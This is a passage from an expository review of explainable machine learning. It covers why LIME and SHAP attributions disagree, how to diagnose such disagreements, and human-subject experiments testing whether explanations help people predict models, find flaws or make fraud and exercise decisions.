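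Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other inputs, beyond what the reader can infer from the prediction alone. SHAP values aren't informative about decision trees of unlimited size, but they become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactuals become informative if the reader knows a limit on how fast the output can change. Including such facts about the model could therefore make an explanation more useful, with little extra work for whoever provides it.

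### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose checking the outputs, the value functions and baselines, and the sampling error before calling a disagreement real. For LIME and SHAP, their protocol can become a five-step procedure:

1. Check that both explanations concern the same model, class and output scale, and that their numbers have the same meaning.
2. Give both methods the same replacement values.
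3. Raise the sample counts until reruns of each method differ much less than the two methods do.
4. Compare the explanations again.
5. If they still disagree, decide which question the reader is asking, or test the disputed feature directly on the model.

The check on the model matters because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the explanations differed on at least one top-three feature, and in 8.0% they shared none. If a lender has retrained its model since the first explanation, a new explanation may differ even with identical settings.

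Methods can appear to disagree only because they report results in different units. For the linear credit score described earlier, which rises by 2 points for every 1,000 of income, LIME without binning gives the slope, +2. For an applicant who earns 10,000 less than the background mean, SHAP gives −20, which is LIME's slope multiplied by the applicant's distance from the mean (−10, in thousands). Patel avoided this problem by comparing age's share of all attributions.

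For images, aligning the replacement values means using the same patches and fill colour. For tables, LIME's training rows can also serve as SHAP's background data, with the interventional value function. LIME's bins still prevent a perfect match, so comparing signs and rankings is safer than comparing sizes. Aligning these values also helps with the contrastive explanations method, which lists the absence of a cough as a reason for patient B's high class. SHAP does too if its background is the feverish ward instead of a healthy person.

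In Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between reruns than Kernel SHAP, so LIME may need a larger increase in samples. Feature selection should be off in both methods, since it can set a disputed attribution to zero. Reruns also provide a baseline for the agreement measures. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each input and compared the results using top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. If two SHAP runs share only half of their top features, the same overlap between LIME and SHAP isn't evidence that the methods differ.

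Suppose both methods now switch the same units on and off, use the same replacement values and have negligible sampling error. Any remaining gap comes from their different sample weights, but the weights can produce a gap only if the model has interactions between features, because without interactions a linear surrogate fits perfectly under any weights. The gap is therefore a useful warning that one number per feature is not enough. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods that make different choices reflects those choices and not the model, which seems too strong because this gap depends on both.

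Patient A passes all the checks. Both methods explain the score and replace a symptom with its absence, and neither needs sampling because there are only four possible rows. At a width of 0.5, LIME still gives the fever −2.05, while SHAP gives it +1. As the kernel widens, LIME's coefficient rises to exactly +1, so the difference comes entirely from how the rows are weighted. (With more than two features, a very wide kernel and the Shapley kernel would usually still give different values.) At the narrow width, LIME mainly compares A with patients who have one symptom fewer and score higher, so its negative sign is correct for that comparison. SHAP's positive sign is also correct, because SHAP compares A with a healthy person and divides the 2-point difference in their scores among A's symptoms.

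Testing the model directly explains more than either number, because it shows that a fever lowers the score by 3 in a patient with a cough and raises it by 5 in a patient without one. For a disputed feature such as income, an analyst could run the model at 20 plausible incomes, first with the applicant's actual loan size and then with a smaller one. That takes 40 model calls, compared with 5,000 for a default run of tabular LIME.

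In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of split with an algorithm that divides the data into regions where different explanation methods agree. In one example, the model contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is either 1 or −1. Over all the data, the effect of x₁ is 0 if it is the only known feature and 3x₁x₂ if every other feature is also known. SHAP's value is halfway between the two. Among cases where x₂ is 1, all three values are 3x₁. The algorithm can also split the data to reduce disagreements caused by dependent features, such as differences between interventional and conditional SHAP values. The drawback is that the reader gets a separate explanation for each region.

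### Averaging the explanations or reporting the disagreement

Another response is to average the explanations. Vascotto and colleagues did this for a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, each with its own explanation method. They scaled each list of attributions to the same overall size and took the mean for each feature. Where large attributions had opposite signs, the average moved towards zero, which they considered desirable because it penalised disagreement.

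Averaging the scaled scores would be misleading for patient A. SHAP gives each symptom +0.71 and LIME at width 0.5 gives each −0.71, so both averages are zero. A reader would conclude that neither symptom mattered, although removing either one would change A's class. Averaging makes sense for repeated estimates of the same quantity, such as ten runs of Kernel SHAP with the same background. Explanations based on different comparisons are better reported separately, each labelled with its comparison, such as "compared with a healthy person" or "compared with losing one symptom". Two conflicting charts would confuse most loan applicants, so a lender should work out which comparison the applicant needs and keep the other for its own records.

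*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model instead, by making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective. Developers can then control how much disagreement they accept. This may help if the resulting model has fewer interactions. But agreement produced by training is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

Agreement between methods needs some caution, even when nobody trained for it. *XALIGN* treats it as a practical sign that a pattern is not an artefact of one method, but notes that it doesn't prove the pattern is correct or causal. LIME and Kernel SHAP are also far from independent, since both fit a sum to the model's outputs on artificial inputs. If the model behaves strangely on those inputs, both explanations can be wrong in the same way. Changing the feature within a realistic range and running the model again is a better check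 than agreement.

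## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can be stable and faithful to the model and still not help the person who reads it. The reader may misunderstand the numbers, already know what the explanation shows, or become more willing to accept a wrong prediction. Testing whether explanations help therefore requires an experiment in which people use them.

### Designing the test

To test explanations, researchers have mainly asked people to predict the model's output, find a flaw in the model, or make the decision the model is supposed to support. The choice of task can determine which method looks best. For patient A, LIME with a narrow kernel would help people predict what the score would be without the cough, while SHAP with a healthy baseline would help them compare A with a healthy person.

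The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, may be reasonable stand-ins for loan applicants, but they are poor ones for fraud analysts, who know what the raw data mean and may already have noticed what the explanation highlights.

The control group should see the prediction without an explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, criticise an experiment by Lundberg and others that lacked such a group. Five anaesthetists were better at detecting the risk of low blood oxygen with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but the predictions alone might have helped just as much. Another group can receive a placebo, such as an explanation that lists random features, to test whether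 the content matters.

Besides accuracy and speed, the test should measure over-reliance, which is how often people follow the model when it is wrong. Measuring this takes many cases. If the model is right 85% of the time and each person sees 20 cases, only three can reveal over-reliance. Adding wrong predictions gives a better estimate, but participants may notice the errors and trust the model less than they would at work.

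A test needs about 350 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. It needs more if each person makes many decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

### The first experiments with LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three experiments with people in 2016. The first used two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, in which the word "Posting" appeared almost only in the atheism class. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The other was trained on posts with many such misleading words removed, and it classified 88.6% of the held-out posts and 69.0% of the web pages correctly. Anyone who relied on the held-out posts would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web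 pages.

Crowd workers compared explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. They saw at most six posts, with at most six words per explanation. The four settings, each with 100 participants, combined LIME or a simpler explanation method with posts picked either at random or to cover as many important words as possible. People were good at identifying the better classifier in all four settings, and they did better with LIME than with the simpler method. But no group saw the posts and predictions without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

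In the word-removal experiment, ten crowd workers read LIME explanations from the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each worker. Five new workers then repeated the task on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and another round produced 250 classifiers. The classifiers became more accurate on the websites, although the workers knew nothing about machine learning and had never seen those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. The result is encouraging because it measures improvement in the model, not opinions about the explanations. Again there was no comparison group, such as workers who marked words in the posts without knowing which ones LIME had selected.

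The best-known experiment used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then showed the same pictures with LIME explanations and repeated the questions.

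| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Many more students mentioned snow after seeing the explanations, and the explanations probably caused much of the increase. But the students had also looked at the pictures a second time, and no control group did so without explanations. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier. If explanations had lowered the students' trust in a good classifier by the same amount, they would have made the students more suspicious but no better at telling good classifiers from bad ones.

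In 2017, Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit the way SHAP does. They described the fever and cough score to 30 crowd workers and asked them to divide patient A's score of 2 between the two symptoms. Another 52 participants read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won $5, because the prize depended only on the best result. They were asked to divide the money among the men, to whom SHAP gives $3, $2 and nothing. In both stories, the most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the rival methods.

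This is evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural. It doesn't show that SHAP values are useful, because the participants already knew how the score worked and never had to use an explanation.

### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions. The models were neural networks that predicted whether film reviews were positive and whether people in the Adult census data earned over $50,000.

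They used two tests:

- **Forward simulation:** Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** Participants saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

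Hase and Bansal took several precautions that made the results easier to interpret. Participants never saw explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the model's output, because a LIME explanation can reveal the answer by showing the surrogate's predicted probability. Participants had to answer every question, so a method couldn't look good just because people skipped the hard cases. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so participants couldn't do well by giving the true answer instead of the model's.

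The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, across both tests. Before seeing explanations, participants had an accuracy of about 63% on reviews and 71% on census data. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction very probably stays the same, the prototype method compares the input with a similar known case, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that changes the prediction.

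| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on census data shows a clear improvement. This result needs some caution because the table contains ten comparisons. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. Practice could also have raised the scores in the second round, since no group repeated the task without explanations. The small changes for most methods suggest that practice had little effect.

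One review shows how LIME could fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid", and the model rated it as negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but their weights were below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, which was too small for a reader to predict the change from them.

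Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating on both datasets, 4.78 for reviews and 5.36 for census data, even though it hardly helped participants with the reviews. The ratings didn't predict whether a participant would answer correctly, but the study was too small to rule out a modest link.

Helping people predict a model's output may not help them make better decisions either. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which people's success at using explanations to predict the model's output didn't indicate how much the explanations helped them with a real task.

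### Finding flaws in a model

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists look for problems in the Adult census data and a model trained on it. Six used charts from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and needs no post-hoc explanation. The other five used SHAP with an ensemble of decision trees. Both groups had charts for the whole dataset as well as for single predictions.

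The researchers had prepared six issues for the 11 participants to find. For example, they had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned over $50,000, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. Predicted incomes therefore jumped at 38. Participants found 2.5 of the six issues on average, and only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One noted that the charts clearly showed a strong effect at 38, admitted not knowing why, and decided it made sense. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

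Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. They gave about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important features carried the labels of the most important ones. People who saw the additive model's charts answered factual questions about them more accurately and with less mental effort than people who saw SHAP's. Those who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less likely to consider it ready for deployment. About two thirds of all participants rated it as ready.

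The two experiments show that data scientists may misread SHAP charts and trust them too much, even with a tutorial at hand. Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available. Neither experiment had a group that searched for flaws without a tool, so the results don't show whether SHAP helped or hindered the search.

### Helping fraud analysts decide

Two experiments tested LIME and SHAP on the same real decision, with the same three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model gave each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approved purchases below 500 and rejected those above 617, and analysts reviewed most of the ones in between. The analysts therefore worked mainly on cases where the score didn't clearly indicate fraud or a legitimate purchase.

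In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first gave the analysts only the purchase data, then added the model's score, and finally the explanations. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The researchers tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes, including two sets of placebo explanations. One set listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the seconds in the purchase time.

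| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| … and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| … and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
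| … and random features | not tested | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| … and irrelevant details | not tested | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

The two experiments found opposite effects of the score, which lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 percentage points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in 2022. Their results for explanations differ less. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier experiment as finding a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gains over the score alone were not significant. Neither experiment therefore gives good evidence that LIME or SHAP improved the analysts' accuracy.

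The share of fraudulent purchases probably explains much of the disagreement about the score. Jesus and colleagues raised it to 50%, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate of 15%. Analysts who are used to seeing fraud in about one case in seven may approve too many purchases when half are fraudulent, and those in the 2021 study caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud. Hase and Bansal had good reason to balance their data, because they were testing whether people understood the model. In a test of real decisions, balancing the cases can mislead participants who rely on their experience.

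In the 2022 experiment, the analysts could also refer suspicious purchases to a senior colleague, as they would at work, whereas in 2021 they had to approve or reject every purchase. By 2022 they had also seen all three kinds of explanation.

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. At the 15% rate, an analyst who approved every purchase would be right about 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table, but would catch no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the purchase price and a wrongly rejected purchase as costing 0.8 times the price, including the chance that the customer would never return. By this measure, analysts did not do significantly better with explanations than with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made them significantly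 slower, and the placebo explanations did about as well as the real ones.

The analysts did feel more confident with real explanations. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Their confidence fell when the explanations were random or irrelevant, so they seem to have noticed the difference. But real explanations didn't reduce the number of cases they referred to a senior colleague, although greater confidence presumably should have.

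Three analysts are too few to show whether explanations can help with fraud detection. With 500 purchases per group and a fraud rate of 15%, each group contained only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, a gap that could easily be chance. Both experiments also added information in a fixed order. In 2022, SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, and the placebos came last. The analysts may have become quicker at ignoring explanations over time, which would make decisions with SHAP look slower than they should.

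In the 2021 experiment, the analysts rated LIME less helpful than the other two methods for working quickly. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features across all its explanations, and one feature appeared in 90% of them. Explanations that are nearly the same for every purchase can't help analysts much in telling fraud from honest purchases. LIME's wide default kernel may cause this repetition, although the researchers didn't test that. In interviews after the later experiment, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their past decisions. They also suggested rearranging the screen around the relevant data so they wouldn't have to read all of it.

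### Over-reliance and learning

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* reports a much larger experiment, by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. Participants answered five questions without help, then 14 with one of the forms of support below, then five more without help. The AI's suggestions were right for ten of the 14 questions.

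The contrastive explanations compared the AI's choice with the one people would probably make. For a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the explanation was that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates was better for flexibility. The ordinary explanations only listed the advantages of pilates. To produce the contrastive explanations, a separate model trained on other people's answers predicted the human choice, and GPT-4 turned the comparison into text.

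| Support | Correct on later questions without help | Correct with support | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | does not apply |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | not listed | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

Buçinca and colleagues found that people learned significantly more from explanations that drew a contrast with a likely human choice than from ordinary explanations. The gain, measured straight after the task, was 8 percentage points on five questions, or less than half a question per person. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking benefited most. The result supports choosing a foil that the reader has in mind, but it isn't evidence for the contrastive explanations method of Dhurandhar and colleagues,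 in which the software picks the foil.

Neither kind of explanation prevented over-reliance. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants with AI support were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions alone. Support still raised overall accuracy, because the AI was right more often than people working alone, but participants with support did worse than the AI itself, which was right 71% of the time. No group saw the AI's suggestions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations reduced or increased over-reliance.

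People's opinions were again a poor guide. How much they learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. A measure that included trust in the AI was weakly linked to higher accuracy, but also to more over-reliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a similar problem with interactive explanations, where greater trust and a feeling of understanding partly explained why people relied on the AI too much. Participants who actually understood the features better made better decisions with the AI, although they also relied on it more. A test should therefore check understanding with factual questions as well as asking people whether they understood.

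### Counterfactuals and people's preferences

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment with four groups. One group received no explanation, and the others received feature importance scores, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Earlier research had found that ordinary counterfactuals improved understanding and trust, but this experiment didn't confirm that finding. Its design is a good model for comparing attributions with counterfactuals because it includes a group without explanations.

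Other recent studies have tested which explanations people prefer. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers chose between counterfactuals, and they picked the one closest to the original input in only 64% of cases. In a second study, 41 people considered credit applications over two days, and a model that allowed for personal preferences predicted 84% of their choices. This is useful for a lender that offers rejected applicants several options, since the smallest change by the software's measure may not be the easiest for the applicant. The paper doesn't show whether applicants who received their preferred option would be more likely to get a loan.

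*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) describes a larger study of this kind, in which 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as accuracy and satisfaction. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked 17 acquaintances of the researchers whether they preferred a causal explanation, a counterfactual or none in six smart-home scenes. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) tested a tool that includes Kernel SHAP with ten novices and ten experts. Both groups received the same three kinds of explanation, either one at a time or all together, so the study can't show whether Kernel SHAP was better than the others. Such ratings measure whether explanations seem good to people, as does the experts' approval of explanations for 45 invoices.

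### When a language model stands in for people

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs SHAP, LIME and Anchor and has a language model rewrite the results for machine-learning engineers, medical experts or people without technical knowledge. The satisfaction ratings didn't come from people. SHAP had the highest average satisfaction, at 3.9 out of 5 on heart disease data and 4.1 on thyroid cancer data, compared with 3.7 and 3.9 for LIME.

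A language model gave all of these ratings by answering a seven-question survey as if it were each type of reader, for 200 cases per dataset. The abstract reports the satisfaction scores, including one for "domain experts", without mentioning that a model gave them, so someone reading it could easily assume that doctors had taken part. Corrales and colleagues leave testing with people to future work. The ratings may help developers find badly written explanations before a real test, but they aren't evidence that patients or doctors prefer SHAP.

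*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes an experiment with a harder task than rating. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had to predict whether a change to the input would raise another model's output, lower it or leave it about the same. They were right 53% of the time with SHAP values alone and 58% when they also had a written explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. With SHAP values alone, GPT-4o was right 47% of the time, the same as if it had always answered "higher".
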